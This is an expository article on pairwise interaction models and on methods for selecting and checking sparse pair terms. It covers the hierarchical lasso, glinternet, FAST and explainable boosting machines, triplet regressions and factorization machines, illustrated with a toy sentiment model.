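# Sparse pairwise models: finding which pairs of features drive a score, and checking them

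## What a pairwise model computes

A pairwise model is a predictive model whose output is the sum of a constant, a term for each feature of the input, and a term for each of some pairs of features. A feature is any measured property of an example, such as a patient's age or whether a review contains a certain word. No term depends on more than two features. Because the output is a sum, a person can go through the terms one by one to see why an example got a high score, and if the model has only a few pairs, they can read the whole list of pairs.

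Interest in features that act jointly is much older than machine learning. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace it to 1843 and the crop trials of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted, which tested combinations of factors instead of one at a time. In the 1920s, Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance gave researchers a way to test whether two factors act jointly.

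### The score

The simplest pairwise model computes

s(x) = b + Σ w_i x_i + Σ w_ij x_i x_j

The first sum runs over the features and the second over pairs of different features, counting each pair once. The constant b is the score of an example in which every feature is zero. The term w_i x_i is the *main effect* of feature i, the part of the score that depends on that feature alone. The term w_ij x_i x_j is a *pair term*, and the learned number w_ij is its *pair weight*. If features take only the values 0 (absent) and 1 (present), the pair term adds w_ij to the score when both features are present and nothing otherwise.

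When the model chooses between two classes, the score is usually a *log-odds*, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the first class. *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2022) gives the pairwise model in this form. A score of 0 means even chances, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The score is a log-odds rather than a probability because a sum of terms can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

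Take a toy sentiment model that estimates the log-odds that a film review is positive. Its features record whether three words occur anywhere in the review. The constant is 0, "not" has weight −0.3, "good" has +1.6 and "boring" has −1.5, and there is a single pair, (not, good), with weight −2.4. For reviews without "boring", four combinations are possible:

| "not" | "good" | Sum | Score | Probability of positive |
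|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| present | absent | −0.3 | −0.3 | 43% |
| absent | present | +1.6 | +1.6 | 83% |
| present | present | −0.3 + 1.6 − 2.4 | −1.1 | 25% |

Without the pair term, a model that adds up scores for single words cannot reproduce all four scores. It has to add the same amount for "not" whether or not "good" is in the review, but "not" changes the score by −0.3 in the first two rows and by −2.7 in the last two, from +1.6 to −1.1.

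Retraining the weights doesn't help, because in an additive model (one that only sums single-feature terms), the scores of "neither word" and "both words" must have the same total as the scores of "only *not*" and "only *good*". Here the totals are −1.1 and +1.3, and their difference, −2.4, is the pair weight. An additive model will therefore miss at least one of the four scores by 0.6 or more. It could get three scores exactly right, but the whole error would then be in the fourth. For example, a weight of −2.7 on *not* gives "not good" the correct score of −1.1, but every review with *not* and without *good* then gets −2.7 instead of −0.3.

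This failure to add up is what statisticians mean by an *interaction*: the effect of one feature on the score depends on the value of another. The formal definition in the survey by Tsang and colleagues, who also use "not good" as their example from text, comes to the following for two features. A function contains an interaction between them if nobody can write it as one function that leaves out the first feature plus another that leaves out the second. For the toy model it is easier to regroup the terms. The part of the score that involves "good" is (1.6 − 2.4 × x_not) × x_good, so "good" raises the score by 1.6 in a review without "not" and lowers it by 0.8 in a review with it. Somebody who looked only at the main effect would get the direction wrong for every review that contains both words. (The main effect of +1.6 is the effect of "good" when "not" is absent, and that reading depends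 on the 0/1 coding; other codings divide the score differently between main effects and pair terms.)

The features record which words appear in a review but not their order, so the pair term applies even when the two words don't form a phrase. "Good, and not a minute too long" triggers it just as "not good" does. A missing pair weight is also not evidence that two words don't interact in English. The model scores "not boring" at −1.8, lower than "boring" alone, because it has no weight for that pair to make the score positive.

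Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the output. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, give the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm turns the product x₁²x₃ into the sum 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), so x₁ and x₃ don't interact, but x₂ and x₃ do. Similarly, features that don't interact in log-odds can interact in probability. Without its pair term, the toy model would be additive in log-odds, but "not" would still lower the probability by 7.4 percentage points in a review without "good" and by 4.6 points in a review with it. From here on, "interaction" means an interaction in the score.

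Many features are not 0/1, and for an age or a blood pressure a straight-line term is often too crude. Lou and colleagues therefore put a freely shaped function in place of each weight:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, and the link function g converts it to the scale on which the terms add up (the log-odds, for two classes). They named such models GA²Ms, for generalized additive models plus interactions. A main effect f_i is now a curve. A pair term f_ij is a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap with one feature along each axis and colour showing how much the pair adds at each point. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) includes a heatmap of what age and cancer rate jointly add to a prediction. The heatmap for the pair (not, good) has only four cells, three of them 0 and one −2.4. For 0/1 features, the product form is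 as general as any four-cell table, because the constant and the main effects can account for the rest of the table.

Researchers disagree about how easy the heatmaps are to interpret. Lou and colleagues held that a model made only of one- and two-dimensional parts is still intelligible. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) says that adding pairs trades some interpretability for accuracy, since surfaces are harder to visualize than curves. *BAM* (2026) calls GA²Ms hard to interpret intuitively because each pair function can take a complicated shape. It therefore restricts every pair function to the form of an ellipse, whose few parameters a person can read directly. With 0/1 features, this problem mostly disappears because there is only one number per pair to look at.

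### Interaction is not co-occurrence

An interaction is a property of the function that computes the score. It is easily confused with co-occurrence, which is how often two features appear in the same example and can be counted from the data without a model. "Good" and "film" may appear together in thousands of reviews and still have a pair weight of zero, if "film" doesn't change how much "good" adds to the score. "Not" and "good" might appear together in only one review in a thousand and still have a pair weight of −2.4.

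Confusing correlation with interaction causes errors when people look for interactions by measuring how well features predict an outcome. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) gives an example with two 0/1 features that agree three times out of four and whose effects add, so they don't interact. Together they still explain less of the outcome than the sum of what each explains alone, because each partly stands in for the other and the separate measurements count some of the same information twice. In a second example, correlated features explain *more* together than the sum of their separate figures, again with no interaction in the function.

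Features can also interact without being correlated. Suppose an outcome depends on whether exactly one of two features is present (the "exclusive or" of logic), and the features are independent coin flips. The features are then uncorrelated and neither predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) compares several toy models of this sort and concludes that dependence between features "is not a suitable proxy" for their interactions.

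In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) tested how closely learned pair terms track co-occurrence in a real system. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. They added pair terms to the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds the activity, and trained it on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. For every pair of features, they computed the strength of the pair term from the trained weights and counted how often both features were active at the same place in a million web texts. The correlation between strength and count was 0.06. The baseline, the covariance of features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, had a correlation of 0.82 with the count. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one small model and a correlation near zero rules out only a straight-line relation.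 Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pair terms are just an indirect count of which features occur together.

Co-occurrence limits what a model can learn about a pair. If no training review contains both words, the product x_i x_j is always zero and the data don't determine w_ij. If the two words always appear together, x_i, x_j and their product are identical columns in the data, which then determine only the sum w_i + w_j + w_ij. Estimating w_ij reliably requires reviews that contain both words and reviews that contain each word alone.

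### Why people stop at two, and keep only a few

One could add terms for triples, then for groups of four, and a model with every possible term could reproduce any function of its features. The reason to stop at pairs, according to Tsang and colleagues, is that the model remains almost fully interpretable, while larger groups have no picture as easy to read as the heatmap. A pair of words fits in a four-cell table, but three numerical features need a stack of heatmaps, and the reader has to remember one while looking at the next.

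Convenience alone would not justify stopping at pairs if the important effects involved three or more features. People also rely on the *sparsity-of-effects principle*, a rule of thumb from factorial experiments, in which researchers test combinations of settings of several factors. According to the principle, main effects and two-factor interactions usually dominate a system, and only a few of the possible effects matter. *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* extends this idea from designed experiments to predictive models.

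The principle contains two claims, that the effects are low-order and that they are few, and one can hold without the other. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, a 2024 study of a protein that regulates genes, main effects and pairs predicted the protein's function well, and triples added very little. But the effects were not few, because virtually every possible state at every site contributed. Biologists also dispute the low-order claim. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* responds to a reanalysis of twenty protein datasets and argues that even when pairs explain almost all of the variance, larger combinations can be widespread and can determine which mutations evolution can reach.

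With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations that could each have their own effect, which is over a million for twenty words. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports that very few of them have a significant effect in the image classifiers and language models it tested. This supports the assumption that few interactions matter, although the procedure that extracts them already favours sparse answers. It doesn't support the assumption that the interactions are low-order, since the combinations can be of any size.

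The most direct evidence about prediction is still the comparison by Lou and colleagues, in which a GA²M with a small number of pairs came close to the best unrestricted models on many datasets and sometimes beat them. They suggest that complicated functions are so hard to estimate from limited data that the simpler model loses little by leaving them out. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* limits results like this one to problems with a moderate number of meaningful features, and a vocabulary of thousands of words may not meet that condition.

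The number of pairs in a vocabulary is also a problem, because n features form n(n−1)/2 pairs. The three words of the toy model form three pairs, but a modest vocabulary of 10,000 words forms 49,995,000. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost sixteen years of nonstop work. Lou and colleagues, who limited themselves to problems with up to thousands of features, point out that millions of features would mean trillions of pairs.

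So a readable model has to be *sparse*, meaning that nearly all of its pair weights must be exactly zero. The hard part is choosing which pairs to keep. Even a small percentage of the pairs can be too many to read. Koromilas and colleagues also started from about 50 million pairs, among 10,000 features, and found 292,361 with non-negligible strength. That is only about 0.6 per cent, but reading them at ten seconds a pair would take about a month without breaks.

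Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, distinguish two measures of sparsity, the number of non-zero weights and the number of raw variables needed to make a new prediction. The pair (not, good) adds one weight to the toy model but no new variable, since both words already have main effects. A pair of words the model did not otherwise use would also add one weight, but would require looking for two more words in every review.

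## Choosing which pairs enter the model

Fitting a pairwise model only to minimise its error on the training data leaves almost every pair weight slightly different from zero, because some tiny weight always fits the noise a little better than zero does. To get a list that a person can read, one can penalise nonzero weights during fitting or shortlist pairs beforehand, and many methods do both.

### A price on every pair

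The most direct procedure is to add a column to the data for every product x_i x_j and fit all the weights together with the *lasso*, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty). This is the "all-pairs lasso" of *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*. It minimises

loss + λ Σ |w_i| + λ Σ |w_ij|

The loss measures how badly the scores fit the training data, and λ is the penalty for each unit of weight. Users normally choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and measuring its error on the rest.

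The L1 penalty sets some weights to exactly zero because it grows at the same rate however small the weight is. A squared penalty is nearly flat around zero, so it shrinks weights without removing them. In the simplest case (squared error, with uncorrelated columns scaled to length one), the lasso moves every weight towards zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ in absolute value to zero. With λ = 0.5, a weight of −2.4 becomes −1.9 and a weight of 0.4 becomes 0. The surviving weights are therefore too small, and reading them as effect sizes understates the effects.

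With many features, the pairs far outnumber the main effects and make them harder to detect. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* includes simulations with 100 examples and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. In one simulation, main effects made up three quarters of the signal, but the all-pairs lasso had trouble finding them among so many pairs.

### Making pairs depend on main effects

Statisticians have long used a rule called *hierarchy* to limit the number of pairs. Under strong hierarchy, a pair may enter the model only if both of its features have main effects, while weak hierarchy requires a main effect for at least one of them.

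The hierarchical lasso builds the rule into the fit. It starts from the all-pairs lasso and adds one constraint for each feature j:

Σ_k |w_jk| ≤ |w_j|

The sum runs over all the pairs that contain j, so the main effect limits the total size of their weights. If w_j is zero, the weights of all those pairs must be zero too. A non-zero w_jk therefore requires non-zero main effects for both j and k.

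In this form the problem isn't convex, which means that an algorithm can get stuck in a solution that is not the best one. The paper therefore writes each main effect as a difference of two non-negative numbers, w_j = u_j − v_j, and relaxes the constraint to

Σ_k |w_jk| ≤ u_j + v_j

with a penalty of λ(u_j + v_j) in place of λ|w_j|. When u_j or v_j is zero, this is the original constraint. When both are positive, the feature has a bigger budget than its main effect would give it, and pays for it.

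The toy sentiment model shows why this is useful. Its pair weight for (not, good) has size 2.4, but the main effects have sizes 0.3 and 1.6, so the original constraint forbids the pair even though both words have main effects. The relaxed version allows it, for example with u = 1.05 and v = 1.35 for "not", and u = 2.0 and v = 0.4 for "good". The total penalty on these three weights is then 7.2λ, compared with 4.3λ in the all-pairs lasso. (The paper standardises the features before fitting, so a real fit would involve different numbers.)

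A feature could in principle have a budget but no main effect, if u_j and v_j were exactly equal. The paper proves that this has probability zero when the outcomes have continuous noise and a tiny squared penalty is added. The weak version gives each pair two numbers, counts one against each feature's budget, and uses their average as the pair weight. A pair can then enter the model even if only one of its features has a budget.

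Lim and Hastie (2013), in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*, get strong hierarchy without any constraint. Their method, glinternet, uses the group lasso, which penalises the length of a whole block of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), so that a block normally enters or leaves the model as a unit. For two categorical features it minimises

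loss + λ (‖β_1‖ + ‖β_2‖ + ‖β_12‖)

and each further feature or pair adds a term of the same kind. The block β_1 has one number for each value of the first feature, and β_12 has one for each combination of values, which for two words is a four-cell table.

Hierarchy follows from the contents of that table. Any four-cell table is the sum of an average, an effect of each word and a remainder, which is the interaction. Take a table with −2.4 where both words are present and 0 in the other three cells. Its average is −0.6, each word has an effect of −0.6 when present and +0.6 when absent, and the remainder is −0.6 or +0.6 in each cell. So adding the block to the model also adds main effects for both words. These would be zero only if the cells balanced exactly, which almost never happens with fitted numbers. Lim and Hastie prove that this formulation is equivalent to a longer one in which every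 pair's group includes its own copies of the two main effects.

### Ranking pairs on what the main effects miss

Lou and colleagues select pairs for their GA²Ms using the errors of a model that has only main effects. They fit the main effects once and hold them fixed, rank all pairs once by how well they explain the residuals (the outcomes minus the predictions), and keep the top K, where K depends on the available computing power. Ideally, they would fit a surface to the residuals for every possible pair, add the best pair, refit the whole model and repeat, but that takes far too long with many features.

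The ranking method, FAST, replaces the surface with the crudest function that can show an interaction:

1. Fit the main effects and compute the residuals.
2. Divide the values of each feature into a few bins with equal numbers of examples. Lou and colleagues used 8.
3. For one pair, make one cut in the range of each feature. The two cuts divide the examples into four quadrants.
4. Predict every residual by the average of its quadrant, and add up the squared errors that remain.
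5. Try every combination of cuts, and keep the smallest remaining error as the pair's score.
6. Repeat this for all pairs, and rank them from the smallest remaining error to the largest.

FAST is quick because it passes through the data only once for each pair, recording the sum of the residuals and the number of examples in each cell of the grid of bins. Running totals over the grid then give the sum and count in one quadrant for any choice of cuts, and subtracting from the totals for each feature gives them for the other three. The time per pair grows with N + b², for N examples and b bins per feature.

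A word feature can only be cut between absent and present, so the quadrants are the four rows of the toy model's table. Suppose there are 100 reviews of each kind and the outcome is the toy score itself. The best additive model is then off by 0.6 on every review. Its prediction is too high when neither or both words are present, and too low when only one is. The residuals average zero among reviews with "not" and among those without it, and likewise for "good". But the averages in the four quadrants are −0.6, +0.6, +0.6 and −0.6, and predicting each residual with its quadrant's average removes all the error.

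For their 2013 comparison of GA²Ms with unrestricted models, Lou and colleagues used ten datasets and random forests (large collections of decision trees that can use interactions of any order). If the error of the additive model counts as 1, the GA²M averaged 0.84 on the regression problems and 0.81 on the classification problems, and the random forest averaged 0.83 and 0.79. On the five datasets with the most features, they also tried adding the same number of randomly chosen pairs:

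| Dataset | Main effects only | Plus random pairs | Plus FAST pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole (root mean squared error) | 21.62 | 11.37 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| MSLR10k (root mean squared error) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spambase (% wrong) | 5.09 | 5.04 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Gisette (% wrong) | 3.95 | 3.53 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Physics (% wrong) | 28.83 | 28.82 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

These results are better evidence that pairs are enough for accuracy than that FAST finds the right ones. The models on these five datasets had 1,000 pairs each. Pole has fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, so a random choice of 1,000 includes most of the good ones, and random pairs did bring most of the improvement. Gisette is a better test, because its 5,000 features form about 12.5 million pairs. FAST clearly did better on average than random pairs there, although the differences are not large compared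 with the variation between runs. A list of 1,000 pairs is too long for most readers. Lou and colleagues suggest ranking the terms of the finished model by how much they vary across the data and reading from the top.

They also tested the ranking on artificial data whose true pairs they knew. With 10 features and a million examples, FAST usually ranked every true pair above every false one. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, it needed a million examples or more to reach an average precision of 0.7 (1 would be a perfect ranking), and it did badly when there were fewer examples than pairs. Examples are much scarcer relative to pairs with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which forms about 50 million pairs, and perhaps tens of thousands of texts.

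*Explainable boosting machines* (EBMs), a widely used kind of GA²M, choose their pairs with FAST. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2026) describes how an EBM is trained. The algorithm divides each feature's values into bins, then cycles through the features many times. At each feature, it fits a very small decision tree to the current residuals and adds a fraction of that tree to the feature's curve. Because every step is small, the order of the features matters little. After fitting these main effects, the algorithm uses FAST to pick the pairs and builds their surfaces by the same cyclic procedure. The curves and surfaces are step functions, with one value per bin or combination of bins.

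Hu, Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo claimed to have a better filter in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023). They replace the four quadrants with a small tree that splits on one feature and fits bent lines in the other. They try each pair in both orders and rank the pairs by the smaller error. Unlike an EBM, their algorithm then returns to the main effects and repeats the cycle of fitting and filtering.

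In simulations by Hu and colleagues, FAST missed pairs for two reasons. Some effects went up and down like a sine wave, which four flat quadrants cannot fit. In other cases, features were correlated, and false pairs that resembled strong true ones pushed weak true ones down the ranking. The new method found the weak pairs in its second round, after the strong ones were already in the model, so part of its advantage came from repeating the search. On one simulated problem with correlated features and 50,000 examples, its mean squared error was 0.286, against 0.505 for the EBM, where noise alone accounts for 0.25. On a million real mortgages, the two were nearly equal, with an AUC (the chance that the model ranks a troubled loan above a sound one) of 0.856 for the new method and 0.853 for the EBM. Hu and colleagues were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.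 For 0/1 features, the more flexible tree adds nothing, because four averages already describe any pair of words completely, but the second round could still help.

### One small regression for each pair

FAST judges a pair after fitting all the main effects, and the lasso judges it in competition with everything else. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2026), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, look at each pair separately. Their method, which first appeared in December 2025, fits an ordinary regression for every pair, using only the two features and their product:

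y = a + b x_j + c x_k + d x_j x_k + error

It keeps the p-value of d, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true d were zero. For two words, d is a difference of differences. If the outcome is the toy score, the estimate for (not, good) is −1.1 − (−0.3) − 1.6 + 0 = −2.4.

To decide how many pairs to keep, the method sorts the p-values p_(1) ≤ p_(2) ≤ … and looks for a gap between a few very small ones and the rest. It measures each gap as G_r = log p_(r+1) − log p_(r). The simpler of its two rules keeps the pairs before the largest gap, so it always keeps at least one pair, even from pure noise.

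The second rule corrects for the fact that gaps near the top of the list are larger by chance. If no pair has an effect and the p-values are independent, the r-th gap averages 1/r. The rule therefore multiplies each gap by its rank and cuts at the largest product r × G_r, but only if that exceeds

t = −log(1 − 0.95^(1/(M−1)))

where M is the number of pairs. Otherwise it keeps none. With 1,000 pairs, t is about 9.9. To stop after the first pair, the second p-value has to be some 19,500 times the first, but to stop after the fourth, a jump by a factor of 12 is enough. Under those assumptions, noise passes the threshold 5% of the time. Pairs that share a feature don't have independent p-values, so the true rate may differ.

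A second fit then selects from the surviving pairs and the main effects together, using a variant of the lasso that doesn't allow a term to have the opposite sign from the one it has when fitted alone. A two-stage version fits the main effects first, then fits the pairs to the residuals.

Echarghaoui and Tibshirani ran simulations with 80 to 400 features and 100 to 1,000 examples. They compared their method with glinternet and with Sprinter, which fits main effects first and then keeps the products that correlate most with the residuals. The hierarchical lasso was too slow to include. Averaged over all the settings, the results were:

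| Method | Pairs selected | True pairs found | Selected pairs that are false | Variance explained in new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glinternet | 6,158 | 49% | 71% | 35% |
| Sprinter | 20 | 6% | 91% | 34% |
| Triplet regressions, largest gap | 4 | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Triplet regressions, corrected gap | 5 | 19% | 20% | 30% |

Glinternet predicts slightly better than the corrected rule and finds more of the true pairs, but it selects 6,158 pairs, which is too many to read, and most of them are false. The corrected rule gives a short list that is mostly right, but it misses about four in five of the true pairs. Its low rate of false pairs is probably due in part to the runs in which it selected no pairs.

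On real data, the method chose four pairs of mutations that affect HIV's resistance to a drug. Over 50 random splits of those data, its predictions were slightly worse than glinternet's, but its selections were smaller and more stable.

Looking at each pair in isolation can produce false pairs when features are correlated. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani give an example with normally distributed features that all correlate equally and only one true pair. If the correlation is 0.5 and the true pair weight is 1, then d is 0.6 for every pair that shares a feature with the true one and 0.4 for all the others. With enough data, every pair in the model would therefore look like an interaction. The second fit can remove some of these false pairs, but it doesn't show whether a chosen pair holds up on new data.

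### Does a pair need main effects?

The traditional argument for hierarchy is that a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary. If a model includes the term w x_1 x_2 but no main effect for x_1, then x_1 has no effect exactly when x_2 is zero. If the second feature is instead measured from a different starting point, as z = x_2 + c, the same term becomes w x_1 z − c w x_1, which includes a main effect for x_1. If x_2 is a temperature, the model can violate hierarchy in Celsius and satisfy it in Fahrenheit while making the same predictions. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* quotes the statisticians Peter McCullagh and John Nelder, who wrote in 1983 that "there is usually no reason to postulate a special position for the origin".

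For word features, zero means that the word is absent, so it makes sense to claim that a word affects the score only when a certain other word is also present. The argument about the origin is therefore weak for 0/1 features.

The standard counterexample is the exclusive-or of two independent coin flips, where only the pair predicts the outcome. Here, too, whether hierarchy holds depends on the coding. In 0/1 coding, the function is x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2, which has two main effects and satisfies strong hierarchy. Measuring each feature from its average gives ½ − 2(x_1 − ½)(x_2 − ½), which has no main effects. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani observe the same thing in their method, which fits the model to standardised features. Converting the result back to the original units creates main effects for the chosen pairs, unless the features already had an average of zero.

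So whether the final formula obeys hierarchy is partly a matter of notation, but whether the *search* obeys it affects which pairs can be found. A procedure that first selects features with main effects, and then considers only pairs among them, misses the exclusive-or pair because neither of its features has a main effect. FAST and the triplet regressions find it easily, since they check every pair. The hierarchical lasso can find it too, but with three times the usual penalty, which applies to the pair weight and to an equally large budget on each feature. Glinternet penalizes only the length of the table, so an exclusive-or gets the same penalty as any other table of that length.

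Simulations in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* included a similar case. When the outcome depended on pairs alone, the all-pairs lasso predicted best and the hierarchical lasso found fewer of the true pairs. A stepwise method that considered only pairs of features already in the model did about as badly as a model without pairs.

Word pairs seldom form an exclusive-or, but they can be just as hard to find through main effects. For example, two words might have no effect alone but a pair weight of −2.4 together. If the second word occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the first, then the first word changes the score by only −0.024 on average. A search that starts from main effects would almost certainly miss the pair.

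The better argument for hierarchy is practical. The statistician David Cox observed in 1984 that large main effects are more likely than small ones to come with appreciable interactions. If 100 words out of 10,000 have clear main effects, strong hierarchy reduces the search from 49,995,000 pairs to 4,950. In the simulations, the hierarchical lasso predicted well even when the true pairs involved only features without main effects, because it was better at recovering the main effects that made up most of the signal. The all-pairs lasso was still better at finding the true pairs. Hierarchy is therefore a reasonable default for predicting well from little data, but somebody who wants to know which pairs matter should use a method that penalizes unlikely pairs more heavily without excluding them.

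### Pairs that hardly ever meet

None of these methods can make up for missing examples. Suppose two words each occur in 200 of 20,000 texts, or 1%. If the words are independent, the expected number of texts with both is 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2, and there is about a 14% chance that no text contains both. If each word occurs in only 0.1% of the texts, the expected number falls to 0.02, so only about one such pair in fifty occurs together even once. Related words occur together more often, but most pairs of words are unrelated.

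Two texts give very little evidence about a pair weight. Without its pair term, the toy model would score a review containing "not" and "good" at +1.3, a 79% chance of being positive. Two such reviews would then both be negative about 4.6% of the time by luck, so a search through millions of pairs would produce thousands of false alarms.

By contrast, methods that rank pairs by how much error they remove overlook real pairs that are rare. With 20,000 texts and the toy score again as the outcome, a pair weight of −2.4 accounts for about 7,200 units of squared error if the two words occur independently in half of the texts each, but only about 11 if they occur independently in 1% each. A pair of common words with a weight of only 0.1 would rank higher than that rare pair. This ranking makes sense for average accuracy, but not for finding combinations that drastically change the score of a few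 texts.

The usual remedy is a minimum count, which excludes a pair unless enough examples contain both features. This shortens the search and removes the least reliable estimates. Because the count doesn't use the outcome, it doesn't favour pairs that happen to fit the noise. In text, though, it excludes many word pairs. For two equally common, independent words to appear together in 20 of 20,000 texts on average, each has to occur in about 3.2% of them.

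Setting a minimum count for single features doesn't guarantee enough data on their pairs. In the HIV data, Echarghaoui and Tibshirani kept only mutations present in at least 5% of the 1,005 samples, which left 69 of 211 mutation sites and reduced the number of possible pairs from 22,155 to 2,346. But two independent mutations that just pass the threshold would be expected to occur together in only about 2.5 samples.

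A percentage can also be too strict when there is a lot of data. In the mortgage data of Hu and colleagues, an indicator of late delinquency applied to only 0.2% of observations, but that is still about 2,000 in a million. The EBM ranked several pairs with this indicator highly. The new method did not, although Hu and colleagues accept that the most important pair, the indicator and the time until the prediction date, is a real interaction. The 5% rule would have excluded that pair.

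When a minimum count is used, a pair weight can be zero either because the data contained hundreds of joint examples and no sign of an interaction, or because the pair fell below the threshold and its weight was never estimated. Recording the joint count for every pair, including those left out, distinguishes these cases. Models with factorised weights, which compute each pair weight from a short vector for each feature, can assign a weight even to two words that never occur together, but they have to infer it from how each word behaves with other words.

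## Recovering pair weights from factorised models

A factorization machine is a pairwise model that doesn't store its pair weights. Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, introduced it for problems such as film recommendation, where most pairs of a user and a film never occur in the data. Each feature i has a short vector v_i of k learned numbers, and the weight of a pair is the inner product of its two vectors:

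w_ij = ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ = v_i1 v_j1 + v_i2 v_j2 + … + v_ik v_jk

The constant and the main effects are the same as in any other pairwise model. With k = 10, a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 100,000 numbers for its pairs, compared with 49,995,000 if every pair has its own weight.

Recovering the weights takes only multiplication. *Real-Time Black-Box Optimization for Dynamic Discrete Environments Using Embedded Ising Machines* (2025), for example, expands vectors of six numbers into the full matrix of pair weights. It is harder to tell which of the recovered weights are supported by any evidence.

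### Adding up all the pairs at once

Computing a score doesn't require the individual pair weights. Take one coordinate f of the vectors and write a_i for v_if x_i. Squaring the sum of the a_i gives each square once and each product of two different terms twice:

(Σ a_i)² = Σ a_i² + 2 Σ_{i<j} a_i a_j

Solving for the last sum and adding up the coordinates gives

Σ_{i<j} ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ x_i x_j = ½ Σ_f [ (Σ_i v_if x_i)² − Σ_i v_if² x_i² ]

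The left side requires n(n−1)/2 inner products, but the right side requires only two running totals per coordinate, so the work grows with kn instead of kn². Absent words add nothing to either total. For a review with 200 different words, the right side takes one pass through those words per coordinate instead of 19,900 inner products. Training uses the same totals and takes about as little computation.

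The shortcut gives only the sum over all pairs, so finding which pair lowered a score still requires computing the inner products individually.

### A weight for every pair

Suppose a factorised version of the toy sentiment model has k = 2 and the vectors *not* = (−1.5, 1.0), *good* = (2.0, 0.6), *great* = (1.9, 0.5) and *film* = (0.4, 0.9). Its six pair weights are:

| Pair | Inner product | Weight |
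|---|---|---|
| not, good | −1.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 0.6 | −2.40 |
| not, great | −1.5 × 1.9 + 1.0 × 0.5 | −2.35 |
| not, film | −1.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.9 | +0.30 |
| good, great | 2.0 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 | +4.10 |
| good, film | 2.0 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 | +1.34 |
| great, film | 1.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 | +1.21 |

In a review with "not", "good" and "film", the three pairs add −2.40 + 0.30 + 1.34 = −0.76 to the score. The shortcut gives the same total, with (0.9² − 6.41)/2 = −2.80 from the first coordinates and (2.5² − 2.17)/2 = 2.04 from the second.

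Suppose that no training review contains "not" together with "great". A model with a separate, penalized weight for each pair would give this pair a weight of zero and treat "not great" as praise. The factorization machine gives it −2.35 because "good" did occur with "not", and "great" has nearly the same vector as "good". The vectors are similar because the two words have similar effects in other pairs, such as those with "film".

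Rendle's example has seven film ratings by three people. Alice never rated *Star Trek*, so the data contain nothing about that pair. But Bob rated *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* about equally, so the model learns similar vectors for the two films. Because Alice gave *Star Wars* the lowest possible rating, the model predicts that she won't like *Star Trek* either. On a large set of ratings from Netflix, Rendle found that factorization machines could estimate weights for such pairs, while support vector machines with a separate weight for each pair could not. *Robust Ranking of Port Impacts from Impending Tropical Cyclones* (2026) uses a factorization machine for the same reason. It estimates how many days a storm will affect a port, and data on other combinations of features help it estimate the effect of a rarely observed one.

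But suppose that "not" and "film" never occur together in training either. Their pair still gets a weight of +0.30, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 57%. The model learns the vector for "not" from its pairs with words like "good", and the vector for "film" from its pairs with words of praise. The two vectors were never fitted to each other, so their product of +0.30 is incidental.

An auditor can't tell these cases apart by looking at the weights. An inner product is almost never exactly zero, so even pairs that never occur together nearly always have a weight. If a pair's joint count is zero, the auditor can check whether either word occurred with a word whose vector is similar to the other's. The vectors of "great" and "good" are only 2 degrees apart, so the evidence on "not good" is relevant to "not great". The vector of "film" is 49 degrees from that of "good", and nothing else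 in the example connects "film" to "not". Even with a close neighbour, the weight of a pair that never occurred is only a prediction.

Comparing the weights with general statistics of the data is less useful. *tensorFM* (2026), a relative of the factorization machine that also covers larger groups of features, reports a correlation of 0.40 between its learned interaction strengths and mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. Dependence between features is not the same as interaction, so a higher or lower correlation would not show whether the strengths are right.

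Sharing can also produce a wrong weight for a pair of similar words. If two vectors are nearly equal, their inner product is close to the squared length of either one, which cannot be negative. The pair (good, great) therefore gets +4.10, which multiplies the odds of a positive review by 60. In real reviews, a second word of praise probably adds less than the first, so the weight should be slightly negative. Adding a third coordinate, with +2.1 for "good", −2.1 for "great" and 0 for the other words, would lower the pair's weight to −0.31 and leave the other five weights unchanged.

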